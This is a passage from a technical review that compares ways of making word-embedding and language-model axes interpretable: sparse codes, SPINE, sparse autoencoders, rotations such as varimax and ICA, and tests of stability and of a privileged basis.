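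SPINE replaces the ℓ1 penalty with two terms added to the reconstruction error. One penalises any entry whose average over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. An entry could meet this limit by being 0.15 for every word, which would not be sparse, so the other term adds z(1 − z) for each entry's value z. This is zero at 0 and 1 and highest at 0.5, so it pushes values towards 0 or 1. Including this term made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec, at about the same reconstruction error.

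The ℓ1 penalty depends only on the total, so it is the same whether one entry is off for the entire vocabulary or two entries are each off for half of it. SPINE's limit on averages distinguishes these cases. One of the resulting atoms for "remote" has "villages" and "hamlet" among its top words, and another has "button", "click" and "keyboard".

The dictionary size was again a choice. With 2,000 or more entries, the axes became easier to interpret but did much worse as input for other programs, and with 500 they became harder to interpret. If every word had its own entry, each axis would be perfectly interpretable, but the code would contain no information about which words are similar.

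Sparse autoencoders for language models combine a one-step encoder like SPINE's with the ℓ1 penalty. For a network activation x, Templeton and colleagues compute the value of atom i as

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They train the autoencoder to minimise the reconstruction error plus λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, where dᵢ is the atom. Multiplying by its length ‖dᵢ‖ stops the program from evading the penalty by making atoms longer, as the third term does in Faruqui and colleagues' objective. Many newer sparse autoencoders, known as TopK, drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest values.

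In the three-group example, if each wᵢ is the atom itself and there are no constants, this encoder gives a country the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into the correct code, (1, 0, 0). But if two atoms are only 60° apart, a word on one gets a false value of 0.5 on the other, and a constant large enough to remove it would also remove weak but real values. *From superposition to sparse codes* cites a proof that an encoder of this kind cannot in general recover the best sparse codes.

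Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active for each token. Some atoms represented specific topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the atoms were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were.

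### When is a dictionary unique?

The three-group example has an obvious best dictionary, but it is less clear that real data do. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions under which only one dictionary fits. Suppose every vector is an exact sum of at most k of m atoms. Two conditions are sufficient:

- No two different codes with at most k active entries produce the same vector. Equivalently, no atom in any set of 2k atoms is a combination of the others.
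- The data contain enough varied examples of every possible combination of k atoms.

Any other dictionary of m atoms that reconstructs the data with codes this sparse then has the same atoms, apart from their order and scale.

The proof is short when k = 1, which covers the three groups. If a dictionary of three atoms gives every word a single active entry, two groups such as countries and jobs cannot share an atom, because all multiples of an atom lie on one line and the groups lie on different lines. Each group must therefore have its own atom, pointing along the group's direction. The sparse code has a unique answer here, even though all rotations score equally.

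Word embeddings cannot realistically meet the conditions for this guarantee. Arora and colleagues' code, with k = 5 and m = 2,000, has about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations of atoms. Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random examples of each combination are enough, which would take about 1.6 quadrillion words. Fewer may be enough, so Arora and colleagues' atoms could still be unique. Faruqui and colleagues' GloVe codes fail the first condition. With 270 active entries, it would require any 540 atoms to be linearly independent, which is impossible in 300 dimensions.

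Real vectors are also never exact sums of a few atoms. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data, where the atoms and codes are unique up to an error that depends on the noise. But these theorems describe dictionaries that fit the data well, and do not guarantee that a non-convex search will find one.

Even when the atoms are known, the codes may not be unique. In the three-group example, if codes can have two active entries of either sign, a country can be coded as (1, 0, 0) or (0, −1, −1), and both rebuild it exactly. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that some sparse autoencoder dictionaries allow two encoders to rebuild the data equally well while activating different atoms. It also proves that the atoms and codes are both nearly unique if the reconstruction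 is good, atoms that occur together are nearly at right angles to each other, and the combinations of atoms are varied enough.

### Do separate runs find the same atoms?

Arora and colleagues reran their program from different random starts and found a close match for a large fraction of the atoms. Merging the atoms of two runs gave a set about the same size as that from a single run, and they used this result to choose the size of the dictionary.

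Larger dictionaries for language models are less stable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization. They counted an atom as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same atom in the other run, with cosSimilarities of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of about 33,000 atoms for a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a typical run appeared in no other run. Many of these had clear meanings, so a single run misses interpretable features that another would find.

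Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report a less discouraging result from 96 runs on GPT-2, probably largely because they used a smaller dictionary (16,384 atoms) and compared only the decoder vectors. The average atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

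Stability also depends on the sparsity rule. With an ℓ1 penalty and about the same number of active atoms, the autoencoder was more stable than with TopK: 81% of atoms were stable and only 0.3% unstable. But its reconstruction was less accurate, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for TopK.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable atoms differ from run to run but together span nearly the same part of the space each time. To see how this could happen, they created artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The 80 features outside the plane reappeared in almost every run, while the 20 in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many combinations of directions within a plane give the same sum, so the data determine the plane but not the directions in it. Sparse coding therefore removes the freedom to rotate where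 features are well separated, but some of that freedom remains where too many features share too few dimensions.

The unstable atoms also matter less. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones. Descriptions of unstable atoms tended to mention fragments of spelling, while stable atoms more often stood for phrases or broader meanings. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable atoms collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the atoms could still score well. Repeating the training is therefore a useful check where readability scores fail, as Heap and colleagues found they do.

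This check takes a lot of compute, but Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that six simple statistics from a single run can largely predict which atoms of a TopK autoencoder will reappear in other runs.

In practice, stable atoms do not guarantee stable codes. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M. Matched atoms had an average cosine of 0.81, but the sets of atoms active for the same input overlapped by only 40% (the number in both sets divided by the number in either). Allowing negative values in the codes raised these figures to 0.87 and 63%, but hardly changed the overlap in a vision model. A code with only positive values needs two atoms to represent a direction and its opposite, and such pairs make the dictionary harder to identify. Non-negative codes are easier to read but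 may be less stable.

### Splitting and absorption

Enlarging a dictionary can split existing atoms as well as add new ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how an atom for punctuation can split into separate atoms for full stops, commas and question marks. Each new atom is readable, but the general one has disappeared, even though the network may use it. According to earlier work the paper cites, only about a third of the atoms in a dictionary of twice the size represent something new.

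The ℓ1 penalty helps explain this. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are features of length 1 at right angles, and the vector for "poodle" is their sum, (1, 1). Using both atoms takes a value of 1 on each, for a penalty of 2. A single atom halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), rebuilds the same vector with a value of 1.41, so the penalty is lower. If the dictionary has room for the combined atom, the program can reduce the penalty by using it for dogs and leaving "animal" at zero.

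Researchers call this absorption. In an example from *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), an atom for words starting with S is not active for "short". If every kind of animal has a combined atom, the general animal atom is not active for any word, and absorption has become complete splitting. A zero in a sparse code is weak evidence that a word lacks the feature, because a more specific atom may represent it instead.

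*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates for larger dictionaries and sparser codes. These rates compare atoms with directions that researchers trained on labels, so some of the apparent absorption may be a mismatch with the labels. The review also describes data for which a random dictionary of 1,000 atoms has a lower total of error and penalty than the best possible dictionary of two atoms, so a lower total does not prove that the extra atoms are real.

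*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives evidence that enlarging the dictionary does not eventually produce a set of basic units. Some atoms in larger dictionaries combined several atoms from a smaller one, so growth can produce more complex atoms as well as finer ones. Using a dictionary removes the need to choose a rotation angle, but the choice of dictionary size can change what counts as a single feature.

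## Which approach gives more interpretable axes, and at what cost?

In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues found that people could interpret sparse codes better than the original axes. But in 2017, Park and colleagues found that the same kind of code scored worse than the original axes, while rotations scored better.

| | Measure | Given axes | Sparse code | Best orthogonal rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
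| Faruqui and colleagues, four embeddings | Intruders that people found | 57% | 71% | Not tested |
| Park and colleagues, skip-gram | Distance ratio | 1.258 | 1.089 | 1.596 (parsimax) |
| Park and colleagues, GloVe | Distance ratio | 1.095 | 1.050 | 1.289 (varimax) |

### Why the two studies disagree

Faruqui and colleagues gave three judges 100 questions about dense axes and 100 about sparse ones. The questions came from four embeddings: GloVe and skip-gram, with 300 axes each, and two smaller ones with 50 and 48. All three judges scored higher on the sparse axes, at 70 to 72 compared with 53 to 61. The paper's text calls 57% and 71% agreement between the judges, but its table shows that these are accuracies and that agreement rose from 70% to 77%. With only 100 questions of each kind, chance could easily move a judge's score by five points.

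From each embedding and each code, they took the 25 axes with the highest variance rather than a random sample. That is half of the axes in the two small embeddings but less than 1% of the 3,000 atoms for GloVe. Park and colleagues, by contrast, scored every axis. Both results could therefore be right if most atoms are much harder to interpret than the top 25, or if the gain came mainly from the small embeddings.

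*Word Equations*, Templeton's study using ordinary words as atoms, makes both explanations unlikely. It used a single embedding, fastText, and picked the axes at random. Judges recruited online found the intruder 31% of the time on the original axes and 77% on the code of Faruqui and colleagues, with a margin of error of about three or four points. If people guess whenever a list makes no sense to them, about 14% of the original axes were readable, compared with 71% of the atoms. The gap is much wider than in the 2015 test, probably because high-variance axes are the easiest to read in a dense embedding.

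Templeton's own sparse code, whose atoms have names, scored 80%, and 84% when the judges could see the names. One question had the hint "ant" and the words "beetle", "insect", "devote", "bee" and "ants". A judge could answer it by picking "devote", the only verb, so grammar may explain part of the high scores.

The remaining difference is that Park and colleagues used a formula in place of judges. They do not say whether they measured the sparse code's distances between the 3,000-entry codes or between the original vectors. If they used the codes, the ratio could be close to 1 even for lists in which people easily spot the intruder. Suppose two codes of length 1 both have a value of 0.3 on some atom and share little else. The atom adds 0.09 to their cosine, so their distance is about 0.91. An unrelated intruder is at a distance of about 1, which gives a ratio of about 1/0.91 = 1.10, close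 to the reported 1.089. This is consistent with the sparse code's good correlation with human similarity ratings, because that correlation depends only on the order of the cosines.

If Park and colleagues used the original vectors, the low ratio would be harder to explain, because words with large values on the same atom share part of their original vectors and should be fairly close together. Rare words could be one reason, since Park and colleagues drew top words from a vocabulary of 306,491, while Templeton used only the 20,000 most frequent words.

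The judges' results are better evidence, so sparse coding probably makes axes easier to read than the original ones. It is not yet known whether it beats a good rotation, because neither Faruqui and colleagues nor Templeton tested a rotation, and Park and colleagues used no judges.

### A test with medical categories

In *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*, Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020) compared two sparse codes on medical text. They could not find enough people with the medical knowledge needed for an intrusion test, so they used the category score of Şenel and colleagues with 93 groups of medical terms. They trained GloVe and skip-gram on more than 6 billion tokens from medical and biological articles and expanded the vectors of the 20,000 most frequent words from 300 to 1,000 entries.

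| | Given axes | Code of Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 8.6 | 9.9 | 18.1 |
| Skip-gram | 9.6 | 12.3 | 16.7 |

SPINE, the autoencoder that pushes its values towards 0 or 1, roughly doubled the score, but the older code improved it only slightly. The word lists suggest the same difference. On the axis where "insulin" has its highest value, SPINE's top words for GloVe include "hyperglycemia" and two diabetes drugs. The older code's list is "influencing, lobes, macrovascular, abiotic, hydatid", which is no better than what GloVe's original axes produce.

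This result for the older code is much weaker than Templeton's 77%. Topics missing from the 93 groups may have lowered the older code's score. But SPINE scored far higher with the same number of atoms, so the choice of sparse coding method matters a lot. SPINE's lead is even more convincing because the score uses the better end of each axis. This gives an axis with both signs two chances to score well, while SPINE's non-negative axes get one because they have only one meaningful end.

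Samadi and colleagues chose the settings of both sparse codes partly by how similar the top words were in the original embedding. They didn't tune the original axes this way, and they didn't test any rotation.

### What the new axes do to other tasks

An orthogonal rotation does not affect performance on any task that uses only cosines. The table gives the results of Park and colleagues for skip-gram. The first row is a correlation with human ratings, and the others are accuracies.

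| | Given axes | Parsimax, orthogonal | Parsimax, oblique | Sparse code | Non-negative sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | 0.374 | 0.374 | 0.421 | 0.390 | 0.384 |
| Analogies, meaning | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.640 | 0.566 |
| Analogies, grammar | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.623 | 0.594 | 0.480 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.741 | 0.744 | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| Type of question | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.932 | 0.910 | 0.918 |
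| Baseball or hockey | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.960 |
| Grouping in noun phrases | 0.812 | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.829 |

The sparse code does worse on both kinds of analogy, and making it non-negative roughly triples the drop in performance. Templeton found a larger drop with fastText, from 0.88 to 0.65, for a version of the code with 136 active entries per word.

The sparse code gains on two of the four classification tasks and loses on the other two, but most of the differences are tiny. The question test has 500 items, so a change from 0.920 to 0.922 is a single question. The sparse code's largest gain, 2.4 points, is on noun phrases, where a program must decide which two of three words belong together. That is an odd task to use here, because the programs received the average of the three vectors, which doesn't preserve word order.

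### Why a random forest can notice a rotation

Park and colleagues used two kinds of classifier, SVMs and random forests. Rotation affects only the second kind. A linear SVM assigns a class by whether x·w + b is positive, where x is the input vector and w and b are what it has learned. After a rotation Q, the input is xQ. The SVM can use wQ, which has the same length as w, and

(xQ)·(wQ) = xQQᵀwᵀ = x·w.

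Rotating the embeddings and a linear SVM's weight vector w together changes neither the SVM's decisions nor the training penalty on the length of w. Rotation also doesn't affect SVMs with curved boundaries if they depend only on dot products or distances.

A random forest combines many decision trees, and each tree tests one coordinate at a time, such as whether the value on axis 17 is above 0.3. Suppose vectors are spread evenly over all directions in a plane, and the correct label is "yes" when their two coordinates add up to more than zero. The boundary is then a diagonal line. A tree that tests only whether the first coordinate is positive is right 75% of the time, and it needs many more tests to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. Rotating the axes by 45° puts the boundary along one of them, so a single test labels every vector correctly. A rotation that aligns meanings with axes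 can therefore help a random forest even though it adds no information.

The published scores probably do not show this effect. All four orthogonal rotations have exactly the same accuracy on three of the four classification tasks, which would be unlikely with random forests, so the scores more likely come from SVMs. But then the original axes should have matched the rotations too, so the differences of a few thousandths may come from rescaling the vectors or from how the SVMs were tuned.

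### Larger gains with simple classifiers

Faruqui and colleagues report a much more favourable result for sparse codes, an average gain of 4.2 points over one similarity test and six classification tasks. The gain varies widely by embedding, from 1.4 points for skip-gram and 3.2 for GloVe to 5.3 and 6.7 for the two small embeddings. For skip-gram, the similarity score fell from 43.6 to 41.7. They did not test analogies, where the other studies found the clearest losses.

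Part of the gain may come from the classifier. Faruqui and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives each input number one weight. Given the original 300 numbers, it can only divide the space with a flat boundary. A sparse code has ten times as many numbers, and each depends on the original vector in a non-linear way, because small values become zero. The same classifier can therefore draw a more complicated boundary in the original space. An SVM with a curved boundary or a random forest can do that without a sparse code, which may be why Park and colleagues found smaller gains.

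Templeton's results support this explanation. On film reviews, logistic regression was 85.4% accurate with the original vectors, 87.5% with the sparse code and 85.1% with vectors rebuilt from the code. On a question task, the three figures were 84.2%, 86.2% and 81.4%. The rebuilt vectors are sums of atoms and contain no information that the code lacks, so the code's advantage must come from its form.

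The sparse code raised the average score over all embeddings and tasks from 71.0 to 75.2. When Faruqui and colleagues instead kept the original axes and replaced every positive coordinate with 1 and every other coordinate with 0, the average fell to 69.0, so zeros alone do not produce the gain.

SPINE's axes are more readable than those of Faruqui and colleagues' sparse code, but its vectors capture word similarity less well. In the medical comparison, SPINE lowered skip-gram's correlation with ratings of similarity between medical terms from 0.56 to 0.44, while the other code raised it to 0.60. Neither code changed accuracy much in classifying patients' posts and questions.

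### ICA compared with other rotations

Among the methods that keep the number of axes the same, ICA has the best result in a direct comparison, having clearly outperformed varimax and PCA in tests by Yamagiwa and colleagues. Its distance ratio of 1.57 is not directly comparable with the 1.596 that Park and colleagues found for parsimax, because the scores come from different texts and ICA's distances are between whitened vectors. Varimax scored 1.477 in one study and 1.26 in the other, so the set-up affects the score about as much as the method does.

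Keeping only each word's largest ICA coordinates also gives something close to a sparse code. Yamagiwa and colleagues varied the number kept from 1 to 300, and ICA had the highest average at every setting on 14 sets of analogies and six sets of similarity ratings. In the version without whitening, ten coordinates per word preserved about two thirds of the original accuracy on analogies. Templeton's code with 20 active entries preserved less than a quarter, or three eighths after the vectors were rebuilt. The tests and embeddings differ, but there is no sign here that describing most words briefly requires a learned or borrowed dictionary.

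### Sparse autoencoders compared with PCA, ICA and neurons

The same question arises for the activations of language models, where the given axes are often neurons, the individual units in a network's layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early comparison and helped make sparse autoencoders the standard tool. Liu and Han point out that it ran ICA with an unoptimised program from a general software library. Since standard ICA often fails to converge on such activations, this may have made ICA look worse than it is.

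Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared sparse autoencoders with PCA, ICA and random directions in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. They gave the models simple facts to complete and picked out the features that responded most strongly. GPT-4o-mini then tried to predict each feature's activations, and the score was the correlation between its predictions and the real values. In the larger model, the sparse autoencoder scored about 0.64, roughly twice the score of ICA, the next best method.

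They also set the strongest features to zero, which lowered the probability of the right answer by about 78% for the sparse autoencoder, around 1.3 times as much as for ICA. Some of this drop may come from reconstruction error rather than the removed features, because a sparse autoencoder loses information whenever it rebuilds an activation, while a complete set of ICA axes loses none.

Features had a larger advantage over neurons. Those from the main stream of activations scored about 0.6, four times the score for neurons. But a fact activates more neurons than features, and the weaker neurons lower their average. When Chen and colleagues compared single units, the most active features scored about 0.7 and the most active neurons scored below 0.4.

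Liu and Han reached a more favourable view of ICA in 2026, using a program designed for language models. Their test, sparse probing, measures whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept. To recognise world news, for example, the test averages each feature over an article, finds the k features whose averages differ most between world news and other articles, and trains a linear classifier on those k. Each ICA axis counted as two features, one for each sign. Over eight sets of texts, ICA was about as accurate as public sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and more accurate than PCA.

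ICA did this with far fewer candidates: at most 2,304 axes, compared with about 16,000 atoms in one of the sparse autoencoders for Gemma. A larger set is more likely to contain a feature that fits by chance. Shrinking the dictionary did not help the sparse autoencoders. In one layer of Gemma, smaller versions did worse than ICA.

In a second test, Liu and Han removed the features most closely linked to one class of texts and checked whether classifiers for the other classes still worked. ICA did better than the sparse autoencoders when they removed a small or moderate number of features. When they removed more, the sparse autoencoders caught up and sometimes overtook ICA, because ICA has far fewer axes and so lost a much larger share of them. Liu and Han warn that this test is sensitive to its settings.

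These results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who measured how well a language model could describe each feature. Liu and Han's evidence for readability is their annotators' labels. A second expert used new sentences to check the 127 labels that annotators had given with high confidence, and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. But the annotators didn't label any atoms or random directions for comparison, so the high success rate doesn't show that ICA axes are more readable than either.

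The two methods often find different features. Liu and Han matched each ICA axis to the closest atom in a public sparse autoencoder. In a sample from Gemma, the best match had a cosine of 0.73, the middle one 0.43 and the worst 0.09. A random direction in a space of this size would have a cosine of about 0.09 with the nearest of 16,000 random atoms, so the worst match is no better than chance, while the other two are clearly related. The activations also differ. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, atoms tended to respond to a single word or short phrase, whereas some ICA axes stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check" and "cash".

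ICA clearly takes less data and computing power than sparse autoencoders. Liu and Han fitted it to a million activations per layer. Each autoencoder in Gemma Scope, the public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the whole collection took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A high score means little if a dictionary that has learned almost nothing can match it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens by fixing parts of a sparse autoencoder at random values and training the rest. Most of their results come from autoencoders with 73,728 atoms, trained on a layer of Gemma 2 2B.

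In the mildest version, each atom could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Automatic descriptions predicted the atoms' activity with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. The constrained dictionaries scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing one fact about a city without changing others.

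Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores cannot certify that a dictionary has found meaningful features. That is a fair warning, but these atoms are less random than they sound. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction r has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u can be any direction at right angles to r. If u is a meaningful feature, an activation of length 1 along u has a projection of 0.6 on the atom. An unrelated activation typically has a projection of only about 0.02 on r. There is plenty of room for the atom to learn something.

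In a stricter version with completely random atoms and an encoder that could still learn, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. In another, with the encoder's directions fixed instead, only about 30% of the atoms had a description score above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Training therefore does make atoms easier to describe.

Sparse probing is much worse at distinguishing trained dictionaries from random ones. With a single atom per concept, accuracy was 0.70 for both the fully trained dictionary and the one with random atoms, and 0.65 with a random encoder. Among tens of thousands of atoms, one will usually fit a given concept fairly well by chance. This weakens the probing results, especially for large dictionaries, and makes ICA's similar accuracy with a few thousand candidates more impressive.

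A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct its data well while missing most of the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly the frequently active ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were active equally often, TopK recovered almost all of them and the other three almost none.

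### The methods side by side

The table includes the methods that need labels or opposites, although their task is narrower because someone chooses the properties in advance. "All" means that one can recover the original vectors exactly, except for their average if the method subtracts it.

| Method | Labels needed | Number of axes | Information kept | Best evidence for readable axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
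| Varimax, parsimax (orthogonal) | None | Same as the embedding | All, including cosines | Distance ratio up from 1.258 to 1.596 (Park and colleagues) |
| PCA | None | Same as the embedding | All, if one keeps every axis | Leading axes recur when the model is retrained (Zobnin) |
| ICA | None | At most the same as the embedding | All, if one keeps every axis; whitening changes cosines | Distance ratio of 1.57, against 1.04 without rotation (Yamagiwa and colleagues) |
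| Densifier, DensRay | Words in two groups | One or a few per property | All, if one keeps the other axes | Correct ranking of new words by sentiment (Dufter and Schütze) |
| POLAR | Pairs of opposites | One per pair, such as 1,468 | All, if the pairs span the space; cosines change | People's first choice was among its top five pairs for 88% of words (Mathew and colleagues) |
| Sparse code of Faruqui and colleagues | None | Often 3,000 | Approximate | People found 77% of intruders, against 31% on the given axes (Templeton) |
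| SPINE | None | Often 1,000 | Approximate | Category score about twice that of the given axes (Samadi and colleagues) |
| Sparse autoencoder for a language model | None | Thousands to millions | Approximate, such as 85% of the variance | Description score about twice that of ICA (Chen and colleagues) |

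## Do these methods show that representations have a privileged basis?

Axes can be easy to interpret without being special to the embedding. When Şenel and colleagues projected GloVe onto the vectors of 300 random words, the new axes matched many categories, even though those words have no special role in GloVe. Calling a basis privileged makes the stronger claim that something in the architecture, the training procedure or the data distinguishes it from all its rotations.

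### Architecture, training and data

An architecture singles out axes when it treats each coordinate separately. Most neural networks do this with an activation function such as ReLU, which turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45° with the matrix Q from the example of countries and jobs, it becomes (0, −1.41). ReLU turns that into (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0). This differs from the (1, 0) we got without rotating, so the network's axes are not interchangeable with others.

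Word2vec also contains a non-linear function, σ, but applies it to the dot product w·c, which stays the same when both vectors rotate together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the same point about word embeddings in general. They add that an activation function breaks this symmetry, which makes it sensible to ask whether single axes are readable but does not guarantee that they are.

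Training can single out axes even if the architecture does not. Plain gradient descent has no such effect. Let G be the gradient for the word vectors W, and η the step size. If all vectors start out rotated by Q, the gradient is GQ, and one step gives

WQ − ηGQ = (W − ηG)Q.

The rotated run therefore remains an exact rotated copy of the original.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, breaks the symmetry because it divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size. On the first step, this moves every coordinate with a non-zero gradient by about the same amount. If the gradient is (1, 0.1), about 6° from the first axis, Adam's step goes along the diagonal, at 45°. If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies exactly on an axis, the step follows the gradient. So the course of training depends on the axes in which the program stores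 its numbers.

The original word2vec program uses plain gradient descent, so training gives its axes almost no reason to be special. The only slight exception is that it draws its starting values from a small cube, which is not quite the same in all directions. GloVe uses AdaGrad, which rescales each coordinate separately, as Adam does, so its axes could be special. But the values on most of them are nearly normally distributed, which looks more like the result of mixing many features arbitrarily.

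When word vectors are not spread evenly around the space, the data single out certain directions. ICA relies on this unevenness, and some of the axes it finds, such as those for ships or plants, reappear in several languages, which is evidence that the data do single out directions. But these directions rotate along with the vectors, so they can exist in an embedding whose stored coordinates are arbitrary. Finding them does not show that a particular stored coordinate, such as the 17th, is meaningful.

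### The random-rotation control

We can check whether the given axes are special by comparing them with random ones. To get random axes, we fill a 300 × 300 matrix with random normal numbers, replace it with the nearest orthogonal matrix, and rotate all the word vectors by that matrix. This preserves all distances between words, so only the choice of axes can affect the result. Scoring a hundred such rotations with the same test as the given axes shows how well arbitrary axes do. If the given axes do clearly better, the architecture or the training must have aligned them with something readable.

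In the example of countries and jobs, the sum of fourth powers averages 1.5 over all rotations. It is 1 for the given axes, which is worse than a typical rotation, and 2 for the axes at 45°. The data here therefore have a preferred pair of directions, which is the pair at 45° rather than the given axes.

The older studies of word embeddings lack this control. Park and colleagues compared the given axes with rotations chosen to improve them. Şenel and colleagues compared GloVe, which had a category score of 12.0, with random vectors, which scored 5.1. Arbitrary axes through the real GloVe vectors would probably beat 5.1 too, because the vectors for words in the same category point in similar directions and so tend to have similar values on any axis.

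To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the words in each category have an average cosine of 0.2 with one another. Of 110 categories, the one with the most extreme average on a random axis would then lie about 1.2 standard deviations from the vocabulary's average. The score for a category of 91 words is the percentage of them among the top 455 of 50,000 words, which requires a value about 2.4 standard deviations from the average. About 10% of the category's words would reach that value, for a score of 10. The result depends heavily on the assumed cosine, with 0.1 giving a score of about 6 and 0.3 about 15. But GloVe's 12.0 is well within this range, so it is weak evidence that the given axes are special.

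The same applies to the 31% of intruders that judges found on word2vec's original axes, because the top words of a random direction are somewhat close to each other, so some of those lists would make sense too.

Researchers have made similar comparisons in image networks, with mixed results. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that single units seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of units. In 2017, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer of an image network and found that far fewer of the new axes than the original ones matched recognisable objects, parts or textures. Those networks have activation functions, so neither result predicts what would happen with word2vec.

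Axes found by a search need a stricter control than random rotations. Varimax and ICA try many rotations and keep the best, so they should beat an average random rotation even if the data have no structure. A fairer test would run the same search on artificial Gaussian vectors with the same variances and correlations as the real ones. If the real vectors score higher, the difference comes from the shape of their distribution.

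### What recurring axes show

If two training runs differ by little more than a rotation, any rule that uses only the shape of the data will find the same axes in both, as long as its best solution is clearly better than the alternatives. When axes recur across runs, as the leading principal axes did in Zobnin's work, this shows that the rule has a clear best solution for the data.

Agreement between languages is stronger evidence, because the texts are different and nothing guarantees that one embedding is a rotated copy of the other. But different methods can each find stable axes without finding the same ones, as PCA does with its leading axes and ICA does with many of its axes. The data can privilege one set by variance and another by independence, and recurrence alone does not show which set, if either, matters to a program that uses the vectors.

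*From superposition to sparse codes* gives a theoretical reason to look for features in the data. Under its assumptions, a network trained to classify its inputs recovers the hidden features that generated them, but only up to a linear transformation, so the network's coordinates are mixtures of those features. If few features are present at a time, sparse coding can then separate them, though it can't recover their order.

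An experiment in the same work tests whether features add up linearly. An image network's vector for a picture of an elephant, plus its vector for a picture of a pink ball, is close to its vector for a picture of both. The same holds for photographs of a dog and a cat. This is good evidence of linear structure, but it cannot identify any axes, because if f(A) + f(B) = f(A and B), multiplying all three vectors by any matrix M leaves the equation true.

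Axes built from labels are even weaker evidence, because the methods that Dufter and Schütze compared can find different axes for the same labels and all succeed on new words. A direction may also represent more than one thing. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. These vectors came from a search for this behaviour, so ordinary feature directions may not behave this way. But the results show that a successful steering test doesn't prove that a direction represents a feature that simply grows stronger along it.

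### More special directions than dimensions

A basis of a 300-dimensional space has exactly 300 directions. If the data contain more features than dimensions, as with the three groups of words in a plane, the features' directions cannot form a basis, even if the features are real.

The toy model in *Toy Models of Superposition* shows that training can produce such an arrangement. The network compresses five features x into two numbers, h = Wx, and rebuilds them as

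ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

When the features are usually all present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is usually absent, it stores more than two, at angles that cause some interference.

ReLU acts on the five rebuilt features, not on the two stored numbers. Replacing W with RW, where R is a rotation, therefore leaves the output unchanged, because (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW. This makes the two coordinates arbitrary, even though the stored vectors have more special directions than dimensions. Word embeddings may well be in the same situation. If so, the right question would be whether they have a privileged dictionary, not a privileged basis.

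### Outlier coordinates in transformers

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps a running vector for each token. Every layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. The layers read and write through matrices that could absorb any rotation, so the coordinates of the residual stream, like those of a word embedding, should be arbitrary.

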